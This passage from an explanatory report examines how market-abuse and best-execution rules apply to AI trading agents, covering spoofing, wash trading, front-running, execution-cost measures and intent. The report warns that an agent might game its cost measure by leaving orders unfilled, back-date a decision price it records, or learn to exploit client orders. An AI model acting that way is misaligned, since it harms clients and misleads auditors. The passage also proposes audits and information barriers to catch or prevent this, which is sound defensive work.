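The two accounts get identical results on all four measurements, and both records contain every fact in FINRA's description of layering. If the market maker had such episodes often enough, its trading could fall within the rule's wording, even though it never meant to deceive anyone. FINRA's discretion provides some protection, because FINRA expects to use the expedited procedure only in extreme cases, after failing to resolve the matter with the firm.

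The European definition leaves the same difficulty, because whether a signal is false depends on what the trader wanted. Other traders saw the same thing from the market maker and the spoofer, but only the spoofer's bids gave a false signal, because the market maker did want 3,000 shares when it placed its bids. Futures industry groups had warned in their comments on the CFTC's guidance that without a requirement of manipulative intent, some legitimate trading would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden kind.

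Facts from outside this short record would distinguish the market maker from the spoofer. The most useful are the two fund trades, which explain why the market maker placed the bids and why it withdrew them. An auditor could also look at other days. The market maker's large bids should often trade, and it should usually let them once they begin to. It should also cancel large bids after closing a fund position, even when nobody has bought its 200 shares. The spoofer's cancellations should follow the small sales and be unrelated to any other position. The instructions and messages behind the orders would also help, as would the code if a program placed them.

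The Upper Tribunal's *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) shows how much of this evidence a case can require. Three market makers in government bonds at the London arm of the Japanese bank Mizuho traded Italian bond futures in June and July 2016. The FCA identified 233 occasions on which they placed large orders on one side of the book and smaller ones on the other. The traders accepted the details of the record and disputed only its meaning. Two said they had placed the large orders to learn about the market, and the third said he was hedging in anticipation of future trades.

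The FCA compared the large orders with the traders' other business and with everyone else's orders. By its figures, the three had executed even part of only 1.5% of their large orders, while other firms had executed part or all of 72%. They placed about 2% of their large orders at the best price, against 80% for other firms. On average they cancelled about five seconds after the small order had filled, and they had not matched the large orders to client requests or bond trades that needed hedging. Nor had they netted the two sides. A trader who wants to sell 500 contracts and buy 10 can simply sell 490, which is cheaper. (This last point would count against the market maker in the stock example too, until it showed that a separate program had made the small sale.)

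The tribunal found that all three had deliberately and dishonestly abused the market. It upheld their bans from the industry and set penalties of between £57,600 and £223,400. The numbers were unusually lopsided, and the FCA had two months of trading to analyze. An auditor who has only the order record could rarely reach a conclusion from one episode like the one at 10:00. The CFTC's position that one order can be enough is correct under American law, but it is of limited practical use to that auditor.

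The judgment came nine years after the trades, and the traders complained that some of the information they needed no longer existed. The developer of a trading agent can avoid this problem by requiring the agent to attach a reason to each unusually large order when placing it, with a reference to the position or client instruction that the order serves. For the market maker, the reference would be the record number of the fund sale. An auditor could then check that the fund sale was real, that it came before the order, and that it was big enough to justify an order for 3,000 shares. These checks would not prove what the agent intended, but the auditor could make them from records without having to judge intent.

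### Why cancellation rates are a poor test

Replacing all this with a limit on the share of orders a trader may cancel would not single out spoofers, because a limit low enough to catch many of them would also catch much of the market. Wang and colleagues cite an older study which found that traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them within about a second or less.

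The cancellation rate can even be higher for an honest trader than for a spoofer. The spoofer in the example cancelled two of its three orders, a rate of 67%, while an honest market maker that cancels forty orders for each one that trades has a rate of 98%. Counting shares instead of orders raises the spoofer's rate to 94%, since 3,000 of the 3,200 shares never traded, but the market maker's rate is still 98% if all its orders are the same size. The rate also leaves out everything that makes spoofing deceptive, such as which side the cancelled orders were on and what the trader did on the other side meanwhile.

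Cancellation rates are more useful for comparing similar orders. The FCA's 1.5% and 72% were persuasive because both described large orders in the same futures contract over the same two months. In European law, the European Commission likewise lists a high ratio of cancelled orders as an additional sign that may illustrate spoofing, not as part of the definition.

### Wash trading and self-matches

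Wash trading also creates a false impression of the market, but a test for it is much easier to write. The section of the US Commodity Exchange Act that bans spoofing also bans any trade that is a "wash sale" or a fictitious sale, without defining either term. The European Commission describes wash trades as arrangements to buy or sell in which nobody's beneficial interest or market risk changes, or in which these pass only between people acting together. The beneficial interest belongs to whoever actually gains or loses from holding the asset.

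The simplest case is a self-match, a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. Suppose an agent's offer to sell 100 shares at $20.03 is first in the queue, and the agent then sends an order to buy 100 shares at that price. It buys its own shares. Its holdings don't change, but the public record shows that 100 shares changed hands. If it does this ten times, other traders see 1,000 shares of activity that involved nobody else.

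An auditor can find self-matches by comparing the buyer's and seller's account numbers on each trade. The test needs no threshold for size, distance or time, and no exception for market makers. A program can also prevent self-matches by rejecting any buy order priced at or above the account's own lowest offer, and any sell order priced at or below its own highest bid. This may occasionally block an order that would have traded with someone else first, but the agent can cancel its old order and try again.

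Intent still affects how the law classifies a self-match. The SEC (2014) describes an early FINRA proposal to emphasize that wash sales are generally not genuine trades. The current text of Rule 5210 is more lenient toward accidental self-trades, because a large firm may run many unrelated strategies whose orders sometimes meet. The rule generally treats unintentional trades between them as genuine, but requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. For one agent with one account, a specification can ignore intent and forbid every self-match. This barely restricts an honest agent, which has no reason to buy shares from itself.

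The auditor needs more information to apply the test when several accounts are involved. If one person owns two accounts, the auditor needs a list of owners as well as account numbers. If two people agree to trade with each other, the record shows a buy order and a sell order of similar size and price arriving at nearly the same time. The European Commission calls these "improper matched orders", but the auditor would need evidence of the agreement, because unrelated traders' orders routinely match in the same way.

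## Front-running as a rule about information

A front-runner, unlike a spoofer, wants its orders to trade, and those orders look like anyone else's. They are improper because the trader knew about a client's pending order.

### What front-running costs a client

Suppose a client asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares of a stock, and sellers are offering 10,000 shares at each cent from $20.03 upward. If the broker sends the whole order to the market at once, the client gets every share on offer from $20.03 to $20.12. The average price is $20.075 and the total is $2,007,500.

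A dishonest broker first spends $400,700 on 20,000 shares for itself, at $20.03 and $20.04, and offers them for resale at $20.12. It then sends the client's order, which takes 70,000 shares at prices from $20.05 to $20.11 and 30,000 at $20.12, including the broker's 20,000. The client pays $2,009,200, which is $1,700 more than if the broker had not bought first. The broker sells its shares for $402,400 and makes $1,700. The other sellers receive what they would have received anyway, so the broker's whole profit comes from its client. Real losses are harder to calculate, because brokers spread large orders over time and other traders react.

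A broker can also do this damage without trading for its own account. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told some customers about other customers' large trades in advance. Those customers placed 111 orders ahead of the trades, and the broker earned $127,549 in commissions. FINRA found that the orders led to worse prices in 35 instances, which cost eleven institutions about $71,000. An AI agent could leak a pending order in a message to another client, so a specification has to cover the agent's messages as well as its trades.

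### The current rules

FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* bars a broker from trading a stock while it has material, non-public information about an imminent block transaction in that stock. A block is generally 10,000 shares or more. The ban also covers options and other instruments tied to the stock, and the accounts of customers the broker has tipped off. It lasts until the whole block has traded and been publicly reported, or until the information is out of date. Front-running a smaller order may violate other rules.

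Brokers may still trade if they can show that the trade is unrelated to the information. FINRA's examples include trades for an earlier customer order, corrections of genuine errors, and trades by a firm with information barriers, which keep one part of a firm from learning what another part knows. Brokers may also trade to help fill the block itself. For example, a broker that has promised the client 100,000 shares at a fixed price may want to hedge by buying some of them early. The broker needs the client's consent, must minimize any harm to the client's order, and may not put its own interests first. If the broker has sent a clear letter about this practice, it may treat the client's silence as consent.

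FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* is closer to a formula. A broker that holds a customer's stock order may not trade on the same side for itself at a price that would satisfy the customer, unless it immediately fills the customer's order, up to the size of its own trade, at the same price or better. If a customer wants 500 shares at $20.02 or less and the broker buys 300 for itself at $20.01, the broker must immediately fill 300 shares of the customer's order at $20.01 or less. A program could check this from the broker's own records.

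The exceptions are harder to check. One lets a trading desk ignore customer orders that it doesn't know about, provided the firm has an effective information barrier. Another lets the broker trade alongside orders from institutional clients, or orders of at least 10,000 shares worth at least $100,000, if it has disclosed the practice and the client has not opted for protection. The client in the example might therefore have no protection under Rule 5320, but Rule 5270 would still apply.

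The European Union treats front-running as insider dealing. Information about a client's pending order is inside information if it is precise and would probably have a significant effect on the price if it became public. A person who uses such information to trade, or to change or cancel an earlier order, commits insider dealing. The provision on client orders originally applied only to the broker or manager executing the order. *Listing Act Part 2 Market Abuse Changes* (Traynor, 2024) describes a reform that extends it to anyone aware of the order.

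Under EU law, market makers and brokers going about their normal business are not treated as using inside information just because they have it. A company can also rely on an information barrier, as long as no "natural person" who made or influenced the trading decision had the information. Read literally, this condition does not cover an AI agent that had the information and made the decision itself. A specification should count the agent as a decision-maker.

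### Why the order record is not enough

The broker's purchase of 20,000 shares was front-running because the broker knew about the client's order. The same purchase, at the same time and price, would have been lawful if a separate desk had made it without knowing about that order, or if the broker had been filling another client's earlier order.

The order record doesn't show a spoofer's intent either, but a spoofer's orders usually form a recognizable pattern. A front-runner's orders may look suspicious only when compared with a record of who could see the client's order and when. That record is never complete for human traders, since a colleague may have mentioned the order over lunch. It can be nearly complete for an LLM agent if the developer saves the agent's context, the text the model works from when it chooses an action.

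Even a complete record of what the agent saw does not show whether it used the information. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) reports that some American courts require proof of use in insider-trading cases, while others accept knowing possession, as does the SEC's own rule. As of July 2026, no reported case had dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. Michael and colleagues suggest that the SEC might focus on what people at the firm knew when they gave the model access.

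### An equality of probabilities

A specification can express a ban on *using* the client's order as a condition on behavior: the agent's trades for the firm's own account should be the same whether or not it has seen the order. Language models choose partly at random, so the condition has to compare probabilities. Let *A* be the agent's action for the firm's own account, *M* the public market data and other information it may use, and *S* whether it has seen the client's order (1) or not (0). For every action *a* and every market situation *m*,

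P(*A* = *a* | *M* = *m*, *S* = 1) = P(*A* = *a* | *M* = *m*, *S* = 0)

If the agent would buy the stock with 10% probability without seeing the order, it must also buy with 10% probability after seeing it. *M* is the same on both sides because the agent may react to anything the public can see, including price changes that the client's order causes once it starts to trade. *A* excludes trades for the client, which have to depend on the order. Computer scientists call this kind of condition noninterference. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) cites a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer as an early source.

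The equality is stricter than FINRA's two rules in one respect. An agent that stops buying a stock because it has seen a client's order breaks the equality, but neither rule forbids staying out of the market. Staying out is the safest course for a broker without an information barrier, because Rule 5270 applies to anyone who has the information. Such a broker could forbid all but the permitted own-account trades in the stock while *S* = 1. The equality is more useful where the law depends on whether the information was used, as in the EU, or for checking that a barrier works.

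### Testing with paired runs

To test the equality, an auditor can run the agent twice in the same simulated market and change only the client's order. One prompt contains an order to buy 100,000 shares of the stock, and the other contains an equally large order for an unrelated stock, to keep the prompts alike in length and format. The auditor repeats this in many simulated markets and compares how often, under each prompt, the agent buys the stock for the firm before the client's order trades.

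*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used matched sessions of this kind to compare controls on trading agents. It generated the underlying prices and random noise in advance, so sessions differing in one factor started from identical market conditions. Its statistical analysis grouped sessions by market path, because repeated sessions on one path are not independent.

The number of runs depends mainly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. If *p*₀ is the share of runs in which the agent buys without seeing the order, and *p*₁ the share in which it buys after seeing it, the auditor needs about

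*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

runs of each version. This standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Buys without seeing the order | Buys after seeing it | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,750 |

Pairing usually reduces these numbers, because two runs in the same market tend to end the same way. Suppose that in 4% of pairs the agent buys only in the run where it sees the order, and in 2% it buys only in the run where it doesn't. The difference is again two percentage points, but about 1,170 pairs are enough to detect it. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions for $18.60, or about a cent each, so even the larger tests may be affordable, although longer sessions with stronger models would cost more.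 Small differences can matter. If a broker handles 10,000 orders like the one in the example each year, a two-point difference means about 200 extra purchases ahead of clients, which would cost the clients $340,000 at $1,700 each.

The auditor also has to rule out other causes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a test that repeats runs with identical private information to measure how much a model's choices vary by chance. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of runs meant to differ only in a secret. At one stage, a simple classifier told the two versions apart 56.6% of the time, well above chance. The researchers traced this to how they had assembled their data, and concluded that a definitive test would need to repeat runs or generate them in random order.

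An agent might also buy equally often after seeing the order, but earlier or in larger amounts. An auditor can catch such differences by adapting a method from He and colleagues, who show a second model everything an observer could see and ask it which version the agent was in. Let *D* be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions assign to any set of outcomes. The best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + *D*), so if a guesser is reliably right 55% of the time, *D* is at least 0.1. If a guesser does no better than chance, the result is weaker evidence, since a better guesser might succeed.

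Searching the agent's text for mentions of the client's order would be a poor way to test whether the order influenced its trades. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) reports that models never repeated odd phrases planted in private text, even when they could see that text. The researchers then compared how likely a model was to produce a given output after the real private text and after an altered version. This test registered influence at a rate of 54.4% when the model could see the private text and 13.6% when the text was masked.

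Paired experiments outside finance suggest that instructions alone do not stop private information from affecting an agent's actions. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a fact about a user on one website, such as trade union membership, and then completed a task on another. The second site offered options that would reveal such a fact and a general option that would not. The user had told the agents not to disclose personal details. Agents chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions when they had not learned the fact, but in only 31.2% when they had. Even when agents had written in their notes that they must not share the fact, they revealed it 56.7% of the time. Some may not have realized that clicking an option could disclose it, so a trading agent with an explicit rule might do better.

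### Information barriers for language models

It is safer to keep the client's order away from the agent that trades for the firm. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that barriers between a bank's departments depend on employees' compliance. When the traders are AI agents, a firm can enforce more of the barrier in software, but it has to close every route by which the information can reach them.

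The agent that handles client orders and the agent that trades for the firm need separate contexts, with no messages between them about pending orders. They also need separate memories. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote a private fact in their notes in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. In both cases, once agents had written the fact down, they revealed it more than 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar problem when agents load material from several confidential deals into a shared knowledge base.

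An agent can also obtain confidential information through its tools. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, imagines a trader who asks a bank's internal assistant about recent activity in a stock and learns from the answer that a takeover is due to be signed the following week. Shen recommends that an assistant read only the files its user may read, and that banks deploy separate versions for divisions on opposite sides of an information barrier. Even a safety check can leak information if it rejects the agent's purchases only in stocks with pending client orders, because the agent can infer from a rejection that such an order exists.

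Two departments can share an underlying model without breaching the barrier, as long as neither department's data changes the model. Answering a question does not change a model's parameters, so information from one session stays in that session unless other software stores it. Further training does change the parameters, so a model trained on client orders might learn that a particular pension fund buys a certain stock at the end of every quarter, and any department using the model could then benefit from that information.

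Sometimes the agent that must know about an order is the same one that has to execute it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that ordinary access control only decides whether an agent may see information, while information-flow control also limits where that information may go. *SPA* (2026) describes systems that label each piece of data and combine the labels of everything in the model's context. If a client's order were labeled "confidential", an agent that had read it could no longer trade for the firm.

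*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict labeling soon blocks useful work, because any word in a model's context may slightly influence any later word. It proposes measuring how strongly each passage influences the output and intervening only when the influence is large. A label for front-running can also be narrower than most secrets need. It can apply to one stock and the instruments tied to it, and expire when public reports show that the whole block has traded.

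A developer can also train the agent to act as if it had not seen the information. He et al. trained a shopping agent on pairs of tasks that differed only in private facts about the user. They rewarded it for completing the task and penalized it when another model could infer from its behavior which facts were true. A separate model not used in training identified the right facts about 90% of the time before training and about 52% afterward, close to chance. Task completion rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. Rewarding only task completion raised it slightly more, to 87.7%, but made the agent's behavior even more revealing. A trading agent trained only for profit might likewise learn to exploit client orders.

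## Best execution as an objective to optimize

A broker that never placed an order would obey the bans on spoofing and front-running but breach the duty of best execution, which applies to every client order it accepts.

### The duties in American and European law

FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security and to trade there, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The factors FINRA considers in judging diligence include the character of the market (such as its volatility and liquidity), the size and type of the transaction, how many markets the broker checked, how accessible the quotation was, and the terms of the order.

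A broker that does not examine each order separately must conduct a "regular and rigorous" review at least every quarter. For each security and type of order, it compares the results it gets with those it could get elsewhere, including in markets it does not use. If it finds a material difference, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. The factors for this review, which include improvements on the quoted price, the likelihood that limit orders will trade, speed, size and transaction costs, are easier to calculate than those for diligence. The broker cannot transfer the duty to anyone else.

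Article 27 of MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on investment services, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result, considering price, costs, speed, likelihood of execution and settlement, size, nature and anything else relevant to the order. For retail clients, the directive comes close to a formula because it defines the best result by the total consideration, which is the price plus all the client's expenses directly related to execution. For professional clients, firms have to weigh the factors themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) lists what they must take into account, such as the type of client, but sets no numerical weights.

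European firms must also write an execution policy, monitor how well it works, and be able to show that they followed it. ESMA's *Technical Standards specifying the criteria for establishing and assessing the effectiveness* (2025) reports that some firms had not documented why they chose their trading venues or could not properly show that they had followed their own policies.

Both systems let the client override the broker's judgment. If a customer, unprompted, tells an American broker to send an order to a particular exchange, the broker does not have to look for a better one. An AI agent that names an exchange in its orders could therefore give up part of its owner's protection without the owner noticing.

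### The American rule in late 2026

In December 2022 the SEC proposed a best-execution rule of its own. According to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule would have required all brokers to have detailed policies and procedures, with additional ones for certain transactions with retail customers. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC's *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to pursue one. FINRA's rule therefore remains the main detailed standard for stocks.

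The duty of best execution may soon matter more, because on June 11, 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611. That rule, adopted in 2005, requires trading venues to have policies that prevent "trade-throughs", in which one market executes an order at a worse price than another is displaying. If one exchange offers shares at $20.03, for example, a second should not sell them to a buyer at $20.04. Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) explains that the SEC would instead rely on competition and on brokers' existing duties under Rule 5310. CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* reports that, according to an SEC official, some large retail orders might get worse prices, though staff did not expect a significant effect on the vast majority. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC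 official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) responds to the SEC's plan. FINRA thinks the text of Rule 5310 still works but requested comments by September 25 on updating its guidance. It asks which benchmarks brokers should use and whether to create safe harbors (conditions under which it would consider a broker compliant). FINRA also asks about generative AI, according to WilmerHale's *FINRA Requests Industry Input on the Future of Best Execution* (2026).

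### From a duty to an objective

An agent that has to buy 1,000 shares can lawfully buy them all immediately, bid below the market and wait, or spread the purchase over the day. The duty of best execution requires the broker to look for the option that is best for this client, so a program cannot enforce it by rejecting bad orders one at a time. At most, that would catch obvious failures, such as paying $20.04 while an accessible exchange offers enough shares at $20.03.

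The natural way to give an agent such a duty is as an objective. The developer chooses a measure of cost, *C*, and trains or instructs the agent to minimize the average of *C* over many orders, subject to limits on what it may do. A separate process then handles the quarterly review, comparing the agent's results with the alternatives. The law lists the factors that go into *C* but leaves the formula to the developer, who can easily choose a bad one.

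### Three measures of execution quality

Let *s* be 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, *p* the average price paid or received, and *m* the midpoint when the order reaches the market. Let *q* be the best quote available to the client at that moment, which is the ask for a buyer and the bid for a seller. Then

effective spread = 2 × *s* × (*p* − *m*)

price improvement = *s* × (*q* − *p*)

When the bid is $20.01 and the ask is $20.03, a buyer who pays $20.025 gets a price improvement of half a cent and has an effective spread of one cent, which is half the quoted spread. If a larger order fills at an average of $20.035, the effective spread is three cents and the price improvement is minus half a cent.

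The official best quote leaves out many odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit. If the official ask is $20.03 and someone is offering 50 shares at $20.02, a purchase of 50 shares at $20.025 can still count as a price improvement. According to CPA Practice Advisor, SEC economists found that wholesalers, the trading firms that buy retail orders from brokers, trade at worse prices than unprotected odd-lot quotes 15% to 18% of the time.

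Both measures ignore whatever happened before the order arrived, and both cover only the shares that traded. Implementation shortfall covers the whole decision. Suppose that a client decides to trade *N* shares when the price is *d*, that *n* of them trade at an average price of *p*, that the price at the end of the day is *c*, and that fees are *F*. Then

shortfall = *s* × [*n* × (*p* − *d*) + (*N* − *n*) × (*c* − *d*)] + *F*

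### A partly filled order

A client decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00. The agent buys 800 at an average of $50.04, and the price closes at $50.20. Ignoring fees, the 800 filled shares cost 800 × $0.04 = $32 more than planned, and the 200 unfilled shares would now cost 200 × $0.20 = $40 more. The shortfall is $72 on a planned $50,000 purchase, or 14.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Scoring only the filled shares gives $0.04 / $50.00, or 8 basis points.

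The gap matters most when a developer uses the score to choose between ways of trading. The table adds two other agents given the same order on the same day.

| Agent's approach | Shares bought | Average price | Score on filled shares | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys everything at once | 1,000 | $50.06 | 12 bp | $60, or 12 bp |
| Buys gradually | 800 | $50.04 | 8 bp | $72, or 14.4 bp |
| Bids $49.99 and waits | 100 | $49.99 | −2 bp | $179, or 35.8 bp |

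The score on filled shares reverses the correct ranking of the three agents. An RL agent rewarded on this score would learn to bid low and leave most orders unfinished. More data would not correct the mistake, because low bids tend to fill when the price falls and miss when it rises, so the filled shares are a sample of the client's orders biased in the agent's favor.

Effective spread can mislead in the same case. Suppose the agent was slow to send its order, and the midpoint had risen to $50.03 by the time the order arrived. The delay cost 1,000 × $0.03 = $30. Buying 800 shares at a cent above that midpoint cost $8, and the further rise cost $34 on the 200 shares the agent did not buy. The effective spread is only two cents and reflects just $8 of the $72 total. When a customer's own LLM agent decides when to trade and a broker executes the order, the broker's execution reports can look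 excellent while the customer loses money to the agent's delays.

Shortfall has weaknesses too. If the client no longer wants the last 200 shares, the $40 is not a real loss. Valuing those shares at the closing price is also only a convention.

### Evidence from learned execution

Researchers have trained programs to make some of these choices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*, gave a program a small order and a deadline. At each of ten moments, the program could leave its limit order in place, join the best price on its own side, offer a slightly better one, cancel, or trade the remaining shares immediately against existing orders. Its cost was the average price relative to the midpoint at the start, and it had to trade whatever was left at the deadline, so it could not improve its score by leaving shares unbought.

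Tran and Yu trained the program by replaying orders in 954 Nasdaq stocks from five days in 2019, then tested it on 1,964 other stocks using data from 2020 and 2021. A simple rule that waits at the best price and trades any unfilled shares at the deadline cost 17.51 basis points on average, and the trained program cost 2.42 basis points less. It also did about as well as a program whose training data had included the test stocks, both in that period and in 2025 and 2026.

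The choice of measure affected which version of the program performed better. One version measured the market in seconds, shares and cents, and the other relative to each stock's usual trading pace, trade size and spread. The second was cheaper on average before fees, but the first was cheaper for the median order. After Nasdaq's fees and rebates, the first was also cheaper on average in 2025 and 2026, by 0.33 basis points. Tran and Yu had trained both on costs before fees. The differences are small, but they appeared in a careful experiment that used sensible measures, and nobody was trying to exploit those measures.

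Another weakness of replays is that historical traders cannot react to the program's orders. Tran and Yu's replay also contains only the visible orders on one exchange, whereas a real broker could send parts of an order elsewhere. Their estimated saving of 6.17 basis points over trading immediately is therefore too high. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, warn that a simulated result "net of costs" subtracts only the costs its designers modeled. They recommend showing how results change with the investor's size, the urgency of the trade and the trading venue, and treating simulations, paper trading and audited live records as different kinds of evidence. Tran and Yu took one useful precaution on a second exchange, IEX, by fixing their policies before the last ten test days had occurred.

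### Combining measures and limits

A reasonable objective for an execution agent is to minimize the full shortfall, including fees and unfilled shares. The broker's system should record the decision price when the client gives the instruction. If the agent recorded it, the agent could lower its measured cost by dating the decision after the price had risen. If the agent makes the investment decision itself, a separate program should log the price before the agent starts working on the order.

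The specification also needs a deadline, a worst acceptable price, and a rule for which prevails when they conflict. In Tran and Yu's tests on IEX, the deadline forced one sale far below the market price. In a comparison that weighted every stock equally, that sale counted 871 times as much as an average order. A price limit would have prevented the sale but left some shares unsold. A cap on the agent's share of trading volume would reduce its effect on the price, but could also leave the order unfinished.

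Effective spread, price improvement, speed and the share of orders filled are more useful as checks than as rewards. If the shortfall improves while the share of orders filled drops sharply, a reviewer should investigate. The reviewer should also look at the worst 5% of orders, because a policy that saves a little on most orders and occasionally loses a lot can still have a good average.

Benchmarks based on the day's trading need particular care because they include the agent's own trades. In its notice, FINRA asks about one of them, the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all shares traded in a period. Suppose an agent buys 800 of the 1,000 shares that trade and pays $50.10, while everyone else pays $50.00. The average is $50.08, so the agent appears to have overpaid by two cents a share, although it paid ten cents more than everyone else. FINRA also asks whether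 large orders that meet a specified benchmark should get a safe harbor. This rule would be easy to program, but it would encourage developers to train agents to meet the benchmark instead of serving the client.

None of these measures makes an agent obey the other conduct rules. A buyer who places false sell orders may push the price down and reduce the shortfall, so the ban on spoofing has to remain a separate constraint, however much a breach would save the client.

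### Payment for order flow

The payments that brokers such as Robinhood receive for customers' orders can conflict with best execution. Suppose that trading firm A pays the broker 0.2 cents per share and improves the customer's price by 0.3 cents, while firm B pays nothing and improves it by 0.4 cents. On 1,000 shares, the customer gains $1 more with firm B, but the broker earns $2 more with firm A. An agent that maximized the combined gains of the customer and the broker would choose A.

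FINRA allows payment for order flow but has warned that brokers may not let it interfere with best execution, as Mondaq's *FINRA Cautions Firms on Best Execution and Payment for Order Flow* reports. The European Union has gone further, and the Council of the EU describes a ban on receiving payment for sending certain clients' orders to a particular venue.

Where the payments are legal, a developer can leave them out of the routing agent's reward and inputs. Some bias can remain if the broker has sent orders only to firms that pay, because its data won't show what prices other firms would have given. The broker can correct this by sending a sample of orders elsewhere or by obtaining other venues' execution statistics. An auditor can test whether payments affect routing by adapting the paired test for front-running so that only the payment changes.

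Exchange fees create a similar conflict. If the exchange with the best price charges a high fee that the broker absorbs, the broker's cheapest route may be worse for the client. FINRA asks whether brokers should compare displayed prices or the client's net cost. The European rule for retail clients uses the client's total cost. The better reward for a trading agent also uses total cost and accounts for unfilled shares.

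### Judging one trade or many

If the price in the example had closed at $49.80 instead of $50.20, the 200 shares the agent did not buy would have become $40 cheaper and the shortfall would have been −$8, even though the agent's conduct was the same. The shortfall is informative only over many orders, so a reviewer of a single order should ask what the agent could have known at the time, which markets it checked, and which prices it could reach.

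Comparing two policies by their shortfall may take a great many orders. Suppose that the shortfall on individual orders has a standard deviation of 50 basis points. To detect a difference of five basis points between the policies as reliably as in the front-running test, a reviewer needs about 1,570 orders under each. Detecting a difference of one basis point takes about 39,250 under each. A customer whose agent places ten orders a week would need 75 years to collect that many. A broker could combine the orders of thousands of customers, or a developer could compare the policies in paired simulations.

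ESMA warns that if a firm assesses orders for unlike products together, it may miss poor execution in some of them. It therefore proposed nine classes of financial instrument and a residual class, with subclasses where they would make the assessment more effective. For an AI agent, reviewers might also separate orders by model version, since an update could improve execution in large stocks and worsen it in small ones.

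FINRA does not let brokers rely on averages for every order. According to its notice, a periodic review alone may be insufficient for larger orders, and orders a broker fills from its own inventory need individual analysis because of the conflict of interest. A broker can also breach the rule through a poor review process. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports that the online broker Tastytrade will pay $850,000 to settle claims that it failed to properly review the quality of its customers' stock trades.

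## Where the rules assume a human mind

Most manipulation offenses require scienter, a guilty state of mind, whereas a broker can breach the duty of best execution without meaning to harm anyone. Depending on the offense, scienter can mean an intent to deceive, knowledge that a statement is false, or recklessness. The US Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that the main ban on securities fraud requires scienter, and that the word "manipulative" implies deliberate conduct.

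### Why intent carries so much weight

Many manipulative trades are ordinary trades made for a bad reason. Someone who buys 5,000 shares just before the market closes may want the shares, or may hold a contract that pays more if the closing price is higher. In both cases the purchase is real, and the buyer risks money and lies to nobody. According to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018), American federal appeals courts disagree about whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. If it can, courts have to use the buyer's purpose to tell the crime from the investment. Requiring proof of scienter, a guilty state of mind, also protects honest traders, since any large order may move a price and manipulation can lead to prison.

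Legislators can choose a lower standard. The section of the Commodity Exchange Act that bans spoofing contains two other bans, and the CFTC applies a different mental-state standard to each.

| Prohibited conduct | State of mind | What an investigator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None | The trade and the quotes at that moment |
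| Disregarding orderly trading in the closing period, when the settlement price is set | At least recklessness | The trading, plus what the trader knew or should have known |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel before execution | The orders and cancellations, plus evidence of intent |

The first ban applies only within a single trading venue, and not where the venue's software matches orders automatically. A program could check for violations from the quotes alone. The offense requires no intent, although as a matter of enforcement the CFTC does not plan to bring cases over purely accidental one-off violations, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*.

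The CFTC's guidance defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the trader must almost certainly have known about it. The CFTC holds that reckless trading is not spoofing, because nobody can *intend* to cancel an order through carelessness. This makes sense for a person typing orders but leaves a large gap for autonomous agents. A firm that trains an agent on profit alone, never tests it for spoofing and ignores a warning from its own engineers may be reckless, but if nobody at the firm intended the cancellations, the firm has not spoofed on the CFTC's reading.

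The required intent also need not include a wish to profit by deception. Mark's *Spoofing and Layering* describes a 2018 settlement in which Mizuho Bank paid $250,000. The CFTC alleged that a trader had tested the market's reaction by placing orders he meant to cancel, in preparation for later hedging. In all its earlier spoofing cases, the CFTC had also alleged genuine orders that the false ones were meant to help, but here it alleged none. A test that requires a profitable trade on the other side of the book would have missed this trader.

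### Inferring intent from a program's design

Courts can find intent behind automated trading if a person designed the program for an unlawful purpose. The leading example is *United States v. Coscia*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017. In 2011 Michael Coscia, who ran a small futures firm, had a programmer write software that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The software cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when the small order had filled completely, or when any large order began to fill.

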